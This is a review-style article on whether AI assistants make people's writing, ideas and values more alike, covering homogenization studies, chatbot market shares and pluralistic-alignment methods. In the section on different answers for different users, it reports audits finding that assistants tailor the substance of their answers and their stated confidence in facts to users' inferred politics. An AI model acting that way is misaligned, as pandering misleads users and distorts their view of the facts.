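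Another part of the study by Sourati and colleagues gives similar evidence. They trained classifiers to guess a writer's traits, such as party, age and moral concerns, from a text, and applied them to the rewrites. The score for guessing party fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where chance would give 0.49. The errors were lopsided, with the classifiers mistaking Republicans for Democrats much more often after the rewrite. The classifiers also tended to attribute stronger moral concerns to the writers. The writers' views had not changed, since the models rewrote old texts without their involvement. But if a person's party is harder to recognize in edited text, then editing affects more than sentence length, and anyone who learns about public opinion from such text will get a skewed picture.

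### When ideas converge too

After ChatGPT's release, the wording of college admissions essays became more varied while the ideas became more alike, both within an essay and between essays. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues found this in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* by comparing personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after the release. Three controlled experiments indicated that AI use caused this pattern. Raters judged the later essays more creative because the varied vocabulary impressed them. The trends were strongest among applicants from minority groups.

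This is compatible with a narrower range of styles, since an essay can use a richer vocabulary while its complexity moves closer to that of other essays. Together, the two studies suggest that researchers can't infer changes in ideas from changes in wording. Code became more alike in wording but stayed varied in approach on most measures. The essays became more alike in ideas even though their wording became more varied.

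*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies with 61 measured effects, provides the broadest evidence on ideas. Each study compared people who worked with AI with people who didn't. Most used a computer to measure how far apart people's ideas or texts were in meaning, and some used expert ratings. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that AI use made the results more alike, with an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a random similarity score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the effect small, but found no sign that selective publication explains it.

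Many of these studies follow the pattern of Doshi and Hauser (2024), an experiment in which some short-story writers could ask GPT-4 for ideas. According to Lee's figures for the 293 writers, five AI ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1%, but the stories became more similar to one another.

Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that AI made people's output more alike when they had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they listed uses for a paperclip. Moral and political questions seem closer to defined problems. Most people can name only a handful of considerations about assisted dying, so an assistant that always lists the same five could supply most of the ones they weigh.

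Some of the likeness may also outlast the use of AI. In some studies, people who had worked with AI remained more alike on later tasks without it, though Dolan notes that there are few such studies. Lee describes another study that combined 419,344 academic papers with a seven-day experiment. When participants lost access to the AI, their creativity scores dropped, but their work was still growing more alike months later. This is hard to explain if the assistant affects only the text it helps to write.

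None of this is evidence about values. Someone who accepts an assistant's suggestion to add bus lanes may care about clean air just as much as before. Shared ideas most plausibly lead to shared values when people base a judgement on the considerations that come to mind, because an assistant influences what those considerations are.

### Suggestions from another culture

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment on 60 Indians and 58 Americans that came closer to testing values. Participants wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The instructions to GPT-4o mentioned no culture, but its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the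 food and Christmas for the festival.

With AI suggestions, the average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. To find out whose writing had changed, the researchers compared assisted writers from each country with unassisted writers from the other. Suggestions brought Indians 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' unassisted style, and Americans 0.12 closer to the Indians'. Corrected grammar could not explain the change, since errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

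Content changed as well. Unassisted essays on Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, mentioned the worship of the goddess Laxmi, while assisted ones tended to describe sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Among Indian participants, 13 of the 24 writing without suggestions wrote about an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of the 36 writing with them. Three named sushi as their favourite food with suggestions, and none did without them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are too small to establish that preferences changed.

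The email task was meant to bring out implicit values, such as how a person treats a superior. A classifier correctly guessed the writer's country for 83% of unassisted emails and 60% of assisted ones. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time. The suggestions removed most of what let the classifier tell the two groups apart. But the suggestions for this task were stock phrases such as "finds you well", which an employee can adopt without thinking differently about authority.

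After writing, all participants also completed a survey of ten basic values, including tradition, power and conformity. Indians and Americans differed on eight of the ten. Agarwal and colleagues used the survey only to confirm that the two groups came from different cultures, but the same answers could show whether Indians who wrote with suggestions gave more American answers than those who wrote without them. With groups of 36 and 24 people who each wrote only four short texts, this comparison would probably detect nothing, but a larger experiment could easily include it.

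### Does wording shape thought?

In their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that wording and thought are too closely connected for one to converge alone. People speak differently partly because they have had different experiences, so their phrasing carries their perspective. What they read also affects which memories and ideas come to mind next. An assistant that offers the same suggestions to millions of people therefore gives them all the same cues when they would otherwise have searched their own experience. Conversation could spread the effect, because people tend to match the tone of whoever they are talking to.

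The part about cues has the best support, because slanted autocomplete shifted attitudes even among people who did not accept its suggestions. But the assistant that was meant only to improve political conversations left policy positions unchanged. So slanted wording can influence people's opinions, but it is less clear that a common style does.

Phrasing and perspective are also less closely connected than the argument requires. Neighbours who share a dialect often vote for opposing parties, and people who write in the same standard language still disagree. Losing distinctive wording could still matter if some ideas depend on it. For example, an essay on Diwali that never mentions Laxmi loses religious content as well as style.

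### Values in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues ran the closest test on values in everyday use, looking for signs of their feedback loop in the WildChat dataset. It contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a separate website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as many others, because most of those came from automated programs.

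A language model then listed the concepts that people mentioned or implied, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup". An algorithm arranged the resulting concepts, about 5.4 million of them, in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broad themes near the root. Another model picked out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and the main analysis used these value-laden concepts.

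To measure their diversity, take two concepts at random from people's messages and find the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. Let T be the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number in that branch. The researchers' measure, lineage diversity, is

D = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

Suppose a tree has a million concepts. If every pair meets only at the root, B equals T and D is 1. If every pair meets within a branch of 1,000 concepts, T/B is 1,000 and D is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, D is 0.

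The formula averages the ratios before it takes the logarithm, so repetition has a large effect on D. If a single concept made up 3% of all mentions and every other pair was unrelated, D would drop to about 0.5. A month in which many people asked about the same election could therefore look like a collapse in variety. Qiu and colleagues repeated their tests with other measures, including the entropy of topics, which would change much less in that case.

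They first tested whether diversity fell over time. On value-laden concepts, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. Specialized work may have moved from one model to the other, but the researchers doubt that this explains such a large difference on value-laden concepts. If chatbots in general reduced diversity, it should have fallen in both groups.

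In their second test, the researchers looked for breaks in the trend when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences, such as the growth of the user base, change gradually, so if the trend suddenly becomes steeper at a switch, the new version is a more likely cause. The researchers fitted a curve on each side of the date and compared the slopes. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. The result for the later GPT-3.5 switch depended on the measure. On topic entropy, for instance, the trend turned upwards, though not quite significantly (p = 0.06).

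A break when a new version replaces the old one shows that something about the new version mattered, but not necessarily the feedback loop. A version that declined more political questions, or wrote better code, would also change what people asked about from that day on. The loop could be the cause only if the new version had learned from people whom the old one had influenced, and the data can't show that it did. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

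The third test followed the most active 1% of users individually to see whether each person's range of concepts narrowed as more updates took place, after allowing for time, language and other differences. All six estimates, each from a different combination of measure and data, pointed to narrowing. Only two were statistically significant, and neither used the main measure, for which the result was close to significant (p = 0.07). Because the six estimates come from overlapping data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent results would be.

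### What topics can show about values

Even a clear fall in this diversity would not show that people's values had converged, because the measure doesn't capture which side they take. If the nurse types "help me argue against assisted dying" and the student types "help me argue for it", the messages count as identical because they contain the same concept, even though the two people disagree. Conversely, two people with the same religious convictions would count as different if one asked about abortion and the other about fasting.

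People also raise topics for reasons other than their values. A student with an essay due on the death penalty may have no opinion about it, and a novelist may need a dialogue between fanatics. The mix of topics also shifts when different people start using the website, even if nobody changes their mind, though the individual-level test partly deals with this.

The analysis measures the range of moral, political and religious subjects that people bring to a chatbot. Peterson's account of knowledge collapse suggests that a society would lose something if it stopped asking about unusual traditions, even if its members still disagreed about the remaining subjects. To study convergence in values, researchers could classify the position that users express on each topic and track how widely those positions vary. They would do best to use only the user's first message in each conversation, before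 the assistant's reply can influence what the user says.

### No survey has yet measured it

The obvious evidence would be a survey that tracks people's values and AI use over several years. A search found no surveys or panels from 2025 or 2026 that compare the spread of moral or political values with AI use.

Several studies address related questions, but none of those described here tests whether widespread chatbot use makes a population's values more alike. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, published by the Social Science Research Council, about four in ten used chatbots to search for information and 13% used them for news, but these figures don't measure values. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months, but studied loneliness. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in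 *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and measured outcomes such as emotional dependence. Hruschka and Appel (2026) found in experiments with 1,035 Americans that brief chats with a chatbot could reduce political polarization, but they tested only single conversations.

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a field experiment that would follow 600 to 900 adults for six months. Some would use an AI chatbot freely, and others would use one instructed to give balanced perspectives. According to the proposal, nobody has adequately tested the effects of real use over such a period. The experiment would mainly measure which way attitudes move, but the same data would also show whether they become more or less alike.

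Detecting a change in the spread takes more people than that. If opinions follow a bell curve, a comparison between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a given fall in the spread, at the usual 5% significance level, with roughly these numbers:

| Fall in the spread | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 160 |
| 10% | 710 |
| 5% | 3,000 |
| 2% | 19,000 |

With 900 people split into two equal groups, a study could reliably detect only a fall of about 12% or more. The estimates for one conversation a month implied a fall of about 6% one month after the tenth conversation, and detecting that would require about 2,000 people per group. Measuring the same people beforehand would reduce the number of people needed, by about 40% if their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8.

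Randomly assigning individuals to use an assistant would miss part of its effect, because people talk to one another. If a nurse uses the assistant and her husband doesn't, he may still hear its arguments from her. A better study would assign whole workplaces or colleges to get free access at different times. It would need more people than a study that assigns individuals, because members of a group resemble one another. It would also record whom people consulted before, since the effect depends on what the assistant replaces.

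Participants would answer questions about their values in private and without AI, before and after they get access to the assistant. The questions should include hard choices, such as how much pressure on vulnerable patients would justify denying others assisted dying. Participants would also explain each answer briefly by hand, so that researchers could compare the same people's wording, reasons and values. If the effect stops at wording, the explanations should become more alike in style while the reasons and answers stay as varied as in places still waiting for access. If shared reasons come first, participants should start giving the same reasons before their answers become more alike.

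## Do assistants give everyone the same answers, and would more assistants help?

In most of the averaging models, everyone used the same assistant, and it took the same position with each person. In practice, the nurse might use ChatGPT and the student Gemini, and either assistant might adapt its answer to the person asking. Either possibility could keep people's opinions from converging, but only if the answers differ enough.

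### How dominant is ChatGPT?

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for late September. According to the Taiwanese news report *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026), Google announced in August that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. A monthly count includes anyone who opened the app once that month, so a billion a month is easier to reach than a billion a week. Gemini's total leaves out AI Mode in Google Search, which has more than a billion monthly users, many of whom presumably use the Gemini app too.

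ChatGPT's market share depends on what one counts. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses estimates of visits to seven assistants' websites, which leave out phone apps and Chinese assistants such as Doubao and Qwen. 林 also quotes Sensor Tower, a research firm that tracks apps. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives an estimate that combines websites and apps.

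| What is counted | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits, world | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Website visits, United States | October 2026 | 62.9% | 16.5% | 14.8% |
| Assistant apps (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website and app sessions, six services (Graphite) | September 2026 | over 81% | – | – |

The gap between 46% and 81% may partly reflect how often people use each app. Someone who has both apps but opens ChatGPT ten times as often counts as one user of each, but adds ten times as many sessions to ChatGPT's total.

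The formula for the effective number of opinions also works for assistants. Based on the website figures, the effective number of assistants rose from 1.7 in February 2025 to 2.5 in October 2026, as ChatGPT's share fell from 76.5% to 56.6%. Based on Graphite's figure, the number is at most about 1.5. By either measure, people are spread across far fewer assistants than newspapers.

The leading assistant also varies by country. In September 2026, ChatGPT had 68% of visits to assistant websites in the United Kingdom and 64% in India, while Gemini narrowly led in Italy. DeepSeek had 73% in China, although the count excludes domestic assistants that are larger there.

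Many people don't use AI assistants. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD analysis, estimates that 28% of the population in the average country it covered visited the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude website in January 2026. In February, the share was over half among people aged 25 to 34 and about 8% among those aged 65 and over. These figures leave out people who use only the apps. Still, older people are much less likely than young adults to consult an assistant, and its influence would often have to reach them through other people.

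### One word from 105 models

If rival assistants give the same answers, it matters little which one people use. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) tested whether they do, using 96 requests that allowed a one-word reply, such as "Name a tree". Parikh put each request up to eight times to 105 language models (the programs that generate an assistant's answers) from more than 20 developers. One-word replies either match or don't, so nobody has to judge whether they are similar.

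In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies. For trees, 95% of replies were "oak". When asked simply to pick a word, models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that avoided the most common answer mostly agreed on the second choice. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. Asking for something unusual didn't add much variety. When an earlier panel of 44 models was asked to "Name an unusual fruit", 44% of the replies were durian and 34% were rambutan.

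People also favour typical examples, though less strongly. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed examples around 2004, counting only each student's first answer. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students'. For trees, 31% of the students listed oak first. Countries were a large exception, as two thirds of the students named their own, while the models' answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and others. The two groups had slightly different tasks, but a broader population than American university students would probably have given more varied answers.

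Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants is "drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution". The census supports this convincingly for trees, but it is weaker evidence about values. "Name a virtue" was among the least uniform categories, with the most common answer, honesty, at only 23%. The models agreed most where one example is obviously typical, as oak is for trees, and hard moral questions have no such example. Parikh also cites a Center for AI Safety dashboard that comes closer to testing values. On it, models' rankings were nearly identical when they had to choose between options.

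### Longer answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied ordinary open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They gave 25 models 100 requests based on real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones would score 1.

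Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers from the same model were more similar, averaging above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also wrote some identical phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, object that unrelated answers set too low a baseline. Any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar even if they disagree. The team therefore selected pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of these also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary don't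 explain all of the similarity. But neither team collected answers from people, so nobody can tell whether models' answers are more alike than people's would be on the same requests.

The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 new answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80% and many rarer images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They still found strong convergence on one image, but their results mean that the assistant can already produce alternatives for a user who asks differently.

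For a question about assisted dying, the claims in an answer matter more than its images. In *What and Whose Knowledge*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 systems 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They used another model to split the answers into about 70 million claims, then grouped claims that meant the same thing. For each topic, they calculated the effective number of claims, which is e raised to the entropy (measured with natural logarithms). A system that made 1,000 distinct claims equally often would score 1,000, and one that mostly repeated a few of them would score much less.

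The best system, GPT-5, scored 2,621 for the variety of its claims, and the top 40 pages of a Google search scored 3,110, so GPT-5's claims were about 16% less varied. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) gives the same gap as 18.7%, because it measures how much more varied the search results were than GPT-5's claims. Wright and colleagues treat the gap as a minimum because their sample of web pages covered less of what was available than their samples of answers did.

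Answers had become more varied over the previous three years in every model family except Qwen, which counts against the idea that assistants keep getting narrower. Systems that read search results before answering gave more varied answers, with an effective number of around 1,600, compared with 940 for those that didn't. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. For five of eight countries, the claims also matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language one, so answers about a Russian or Indian topic tended to follow the English-language account.

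These scores pool the answers to 200 wordings. Few users ask 200 times or read 40 web pages, so the comparison shows what each source could offer a whole population, not what one person sees. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) similarly found that, in two other domains, leading models often gave only a few standard answers when many were valid.

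### Why the answers are alike

Researchers disagree about which stage of training does most to make answers alike. A model first learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of which rival developers also use. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of good answers. Preference training then pushes it towards the kinds of answers that get high scores from people, or from a "reward model" trained to imitate people's ratings.

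Parikh could compare training stages because a few developers publish a copy of their model after each one. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of replies that matched the most common answer of the 105 models was 23% before fine-tuning, 54% after it and 58% after preference training. The first jump exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning, since a model that has only learned to predict text often doesn't answer the question. So Parikh also checked which of the popular answers each untuned model assigned the highest probability. It was the most common one in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. The preference for the most common answer therefore seems to come from the text the models share, and fine-tuning makes the model give that answer more often.

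*Narrowing the Horizon* names post-training, meaning all the training stages after the first, as the cause researchers have identified most consistently. Jiang and colleagues found one way preference training could contribute. They had 25 people rate each answer and compared the ratings with reward models' scores. The two matched less well when people thought the answers were about equally good or disagreed about them. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training an assistant on those scores will teach it to give that answer every time.

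Models also learn from one another's output, but the evidence that this makes their answers alike is weaker. Jiang and colleagues suggest it as a possible cause without testing it. Parikh traced the word "serendipity" through OLMo's training. The untuned model never gave it in 199 attempts, while the fine-tuned one gave it 14% of the time. The fine-tuning data included output from an artificial tool for picking random words, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. But it did so only 21 times in more than two million examples, so this suggests, but doesn't show, that the tool's output caused the change.

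### Which way the answers lean

Shared answers matter more for a population's values if they lean one way. Earlier results pointed mostly to liberal and secular leanings, with Grok as the main exception. In a 2026 study, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo found a different lean, towards whatever policy already exists.

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) tested whether six chatbots favour a policy more when it already exists. In one scenario, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would lose 1% of their emissions savings. The pause is a new policy in one version, while in the other it is already in force and the staffer is considering repeal. The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, on animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality, and varied the size of the trade-off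 from 1% to 100%. Across 28,800 answers, the chatbots favoured the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% when it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering.

On assisted dying, an assistant with this lean would tend to defend the law where it already allows the practice and advise against a change where it doesn't. Suppose average support is 0.6 in a country that allows it and 0.4 in one that doesn't, and treat the two percentages as the assistant's positions, 0.70 and 0.34. With a peer weight of 0.3 and an assistant weight of 0.2, the averages move to 0.63 and 0.38, so the gap between the countries widens from 0.20 to about 0.25. A single assistant can therefore make people within each country more alike while preserving differences between countries. Nobody has tested the chatbots on assisted dying itself, and people's moral convictions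 on it may limit any preference for the status quo.

### Different answers for different users

*AI Pandering* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok to see whether each assistant gives different users different answers. Language models played users with various political outlooks and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with each assistant over several turns. The simulated users never stated their ideology, so the assistant had to infer it. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the assistant's answers moved towards the user's initial view. This shift appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views.

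Older chatbots also tended to agree with the opinions put to them. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets, and the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. The ratio ranged from 1.6 to 6.2 across the chatbots. The newest was GPT-3.5 or a model of similar age, so these results are weak evidence about assistants in 2026. The debate experiment by Jiang, Guo and colleagues is more informative, because GPT-4o moved much further towards its users than they did towards it, even though it had instructions to oppose them.

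Whether this divides people depends on what the assistant adapts. It would change only its tone if it told the nurse that her worry about pressured patients is understandable, told the student that his concern for choice is too, and then gave both the same figures. *AI Pandering* found that the assistants also changed the substance of their answers. They recommended different news sources to users with different politics and expressed different degrees of confidence in identical facts. A user who hears that a figure is doubtful has less reason to revise a view that conflicts with it, and the recommended sources could keep influencing the user after the conversation ends.

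The audit's 60% to 90% is the share of conversations that moved towards the user. It doesn't show that the substance changes completely, because it doesn't measure how far they moved, which the echo formula requires. In the earlier table, when the assistant's weight came from people's own convictions, a half echo raised the spread only from 0.50 to 0.56 of its innate value, well below the 0.70 without an assistant. Simulated users with extreme politics probably also draw out more tailoring than a nurse who mentions her job and asks one question. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, ordinary chats still brought people closer together. On this evidence, tailoring reduces a shared assistant's tendency to make people more alike but doesn't eliminate it.

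### What more assistants would add

Competition looks like an obvious remedy for the influence of a single source. To see how much it would change, let each person use one of several assistants, and write vᵢ for the position of the one that person i uses:

xᵢ = (1 − a − b) sᵢ + a x̄ + b vᵢ

If people's choice of assistant has nothing to do with their opinions, the two sources of difference simply add up:

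variance of opinion = (1 − a − b)² × (innate spread)² + b² × (spread of assistants' positions)²

If the innate spread is 0.2, a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the first term is 0.5² × 0.2² = 0.0100. If half the population uses an assistant at 0.45 and the other half uses one at 0.55, the assistants' positions have a spread of 0.05, and the second term is 0.2² × 0.05² = 0.0001. The second assistant therefore adds 1% to the variance and half a percent to the spread.

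The addition is small because each assistant still pulls all its users towards one point, and because the formula squares an already small weight. Without any assistant, the spread in this example would be 0.14 instead of 0.10. For competition alone to restore the spread to 0.14, the two assistants would have to be at about 0.01 and 0.99, nearly the opposite ends of the scale.

Real markets would add even less variance. Two assistants add the most variety when they are equally popular, but Momentic puts Grok, the most politically distinctive of the large assistants, at 1.9% of website visits. If Grok were 0.3 away from all the others, it would add about 0.7% to the variance. Many people also use more than one assistant. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* reports that visitors to smaller chatbots almost always visit ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude as well. If everyone consulted the same three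 assistants equally often, they would all get the same answers on average, and the second term would be zero.

One better argument for competition is that it limits a single company's influence on opinion. Suppose a developer changes its assistant's position on assisted dying by 0.2, deliberately or through a careless update. If everyone uses that assistant, average opinion eventually moves by 0.057. If 57% of people use it, average opinion moves by 0.033.

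A second argument is about mistakes. In the earlier example of 10,000 people making estimates, a single shared assistant left the crowd's average with an error of about 0.6. With four equally popular assistants whose errors were independent, the error would be about 0.3. If the assistants' errors correlated at 0.8, it would be 0.56, hardly better than with one. The benefit comes from differences between models, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) states in its title, so having more companies sell similar models would not help.

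### If users choose the assistant that suits them

Rival assistants may not stay similar. A company that can't beat ChatGPT on quality could offer an assistant for conservatives, for Catholics or for speakers of one language. People would then no longer choose at random. The nurse would pick an assistant that shares her doubts about assisted dying, and the student would pick one that doesn't.

Sorting adds a third term to the variance, equal to 2b(1 − a − b) times the covariance between people's innate opinions and their assistants' positions. The table gives the result for two assistants equally far from the centre, in a population whose innate opinions form a bell curve around 0.5. When users sort themselves, everyone below 0.5 uses the lower assistant and everyone above 0.5 uses the higher one.

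| Positions of the two assistants | Spread, users choose at random | Spread, users sort themselves | Gap that opens in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.100 | none |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.108 | 0.134 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.117 | 0.152 | 0.12 |

Sorting makes competition between assistants far more effective at spreading opinions out. With assistants at about 0.27 and 0.73, opinions are as spread out as they would be without any assistant, and they are more spread out if the assistants are further apart. But the population splits into two camps, which is polarization in the strict sense, even though the overall spread looks healthy. With assistants at 0.2 and 0.8, for example, two people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 end up more than 0.12 apart, with nobody between them. Within each camp, people are as alike as a single shared assistant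 would have made them.

Users already show signs of sorting by assistant, such as the partisan split on X between people who ask Grok and those who ask Perplexity. Sorting by country has gone further. DeepSeek had 32% of the website visits in Russia in September 2026 and 1% in the United Kingdom. These differences could protect national or religious traditions from an English-language default, though each national assistant would still make its own users' values more alike.

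However, appealing to a political niche has not yet proved a good way to win a mass market. Visits to Grok's website fell by 27% in the six months to October 2026, while visits to ChatGPT's rose by 10%, according to Momentic. These figures cover only standalone websites, so they exclude the questions people ask Grok inside X. A company that wants a billion users also has a reason to keep its answers acceptable to most of them, which pushes large rivals towards similar positions. It could instead compete by making one assistant agree more with each user, but then sorting would happen inside a single product and would not show up in market shares.

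## Design choices and rules that could keep views diverse

Competition between similar assistants adds little variety, so most proposals aim to change the assistants themselves. Developers and governments could try to change four things: how much weight people give an assistant (b), the position its answers pull them towards (v), how alike different people's answers are, and how much each new version learns from people whom earlier versions influenced. A measure that helps with one can leave the others unchanged. For example, an assistant exactly at the average of public opinion would never shift that average, but it would pull people together as strongly as a biased one.

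### Three ways to represent disagreement

Pluralistic alignment means training or instructing an AI system to represent a range of reasonable views instead of one. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguished three forms. If asked about assisted dying, an assistant with Overton pluralism would set out the main reasonable views in a single answer. (The Overton window is the range of views a society finds acceptable.) A steerable assistant would answer from a viewpoint the user names, such as that of a hospice chaplain. A distributional assistant would vary its answers to match the spread of views in the population, so if 60% of people supported a change in the law, 60% of its answers would support it too.

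The averaging model gives a rough idea of how each form would affect the variety of opinion. The table uses the earlier peer weight of 0.3 and assistant weight of 0.2. It assumes that an answer covering all views pulls the user's opinion towards the average, and that a steered answer only echoes the user's current opinion.

| What the assistant gives each user | Spread, if its weight comes from own convictions | Spread, if its weight comes from peers |
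|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The same range of views (Overton) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| A random view, in proportion to the population (distributional) | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| The user's own view (steerable) | 0.63 | 0.88 |

(The numbers are shares of the innate spread.)

Matching the population adds little because each random answer has a weight of only 0.2, and the answers average out for someone who asks often. After ten equally weighted answers, the 0.54 falls back to 0.50. An assistant that matches the population could also give the nurse and a colleague opposite recommendations on the same question by chance. On factual questions, it would repeat errors in proportion to their popularity.

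The table may understate how well Overton pluralism keeps views diverse. The nurse and the student might each take from a balanced answer only the arguments that suit them, as people do in Banisch and Shamon's model. Their reasons would then change more than their positions. But the ordinary chats in Conlon and Schwardmann's study also contained arguments for both sides, and they brought people's views closer together, so some pull towards the middle probably remains.

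*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) suggests that whether an AI should present one view or several depends on its use. An application that advises voters should probably show a range of views, while a video game character should keep to one.

It also matters whose views an assistant represents. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group answer yes to a question. A model that swapped the two groups' answers would still match the overall result of 50%. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real group of people to compare the model with. Some of the 29 covered more than one such combination, making 38 in all. Only four of these concerned showing a range of views, compared with 16 for steering and 18 for matching a distribution.

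### Getting a model to show the range

Assistants do not yet cover the range of views well. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 Americans. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a measure of coverage that runs up to 1.

An answer could raise its coverage by listing many views, including some that nobody holds, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend a second measure, validity. Suppose people hold ten distinct views on assisted dying, and an answer lists eight views, five of which people hold. Its coverage is 5/10, or 50%, and its validity is 5/8, or 63%.

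Training can make a model's answers cover more views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes a model rewarded for each view in its answer that matched one on a reference list, and for not repeating itself. Each view could match only one entry, so a paraphrase earned nothing extra. On an automatic test of coverage, a model with three billion parameters scored 17 with an ordinary prompt, 27 when the prompt asked for several views, and 47 after training. The trained model also beat an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters that had not been trained this way. However, a machine wrote the reference views and people only reviewed them afterwards, so the model would get no reward for a view that the machine missed.

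The same problem affects the human ratings that developers use in training. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular answers, the raters' choices can't reveal this difference, however diverse the raters are.

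In one study, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four possible answers to everyday requests. The answers differed in the values they expressed, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. A model classified the values in each answer with 80% to 91% accuracy, so the 41% figure is approximate.

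To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues asked a model once to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", instead of running it several times as developers usually do. The share of sets with at least one answer expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%. For values that stress economic and physical security, it rose from 30% to 53%. Models trained on people's choices from such sets learned their differing preferences better than models trained on answers from 21 different systems. Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons that other developers can train on.

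Making a model's choice of words more random, the most obvious way to vary its answers, works less well. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites evidence that the added randomness produces more incoherence than novelty, and Zhang and colleagues found that it did not reliably widen the range of values.

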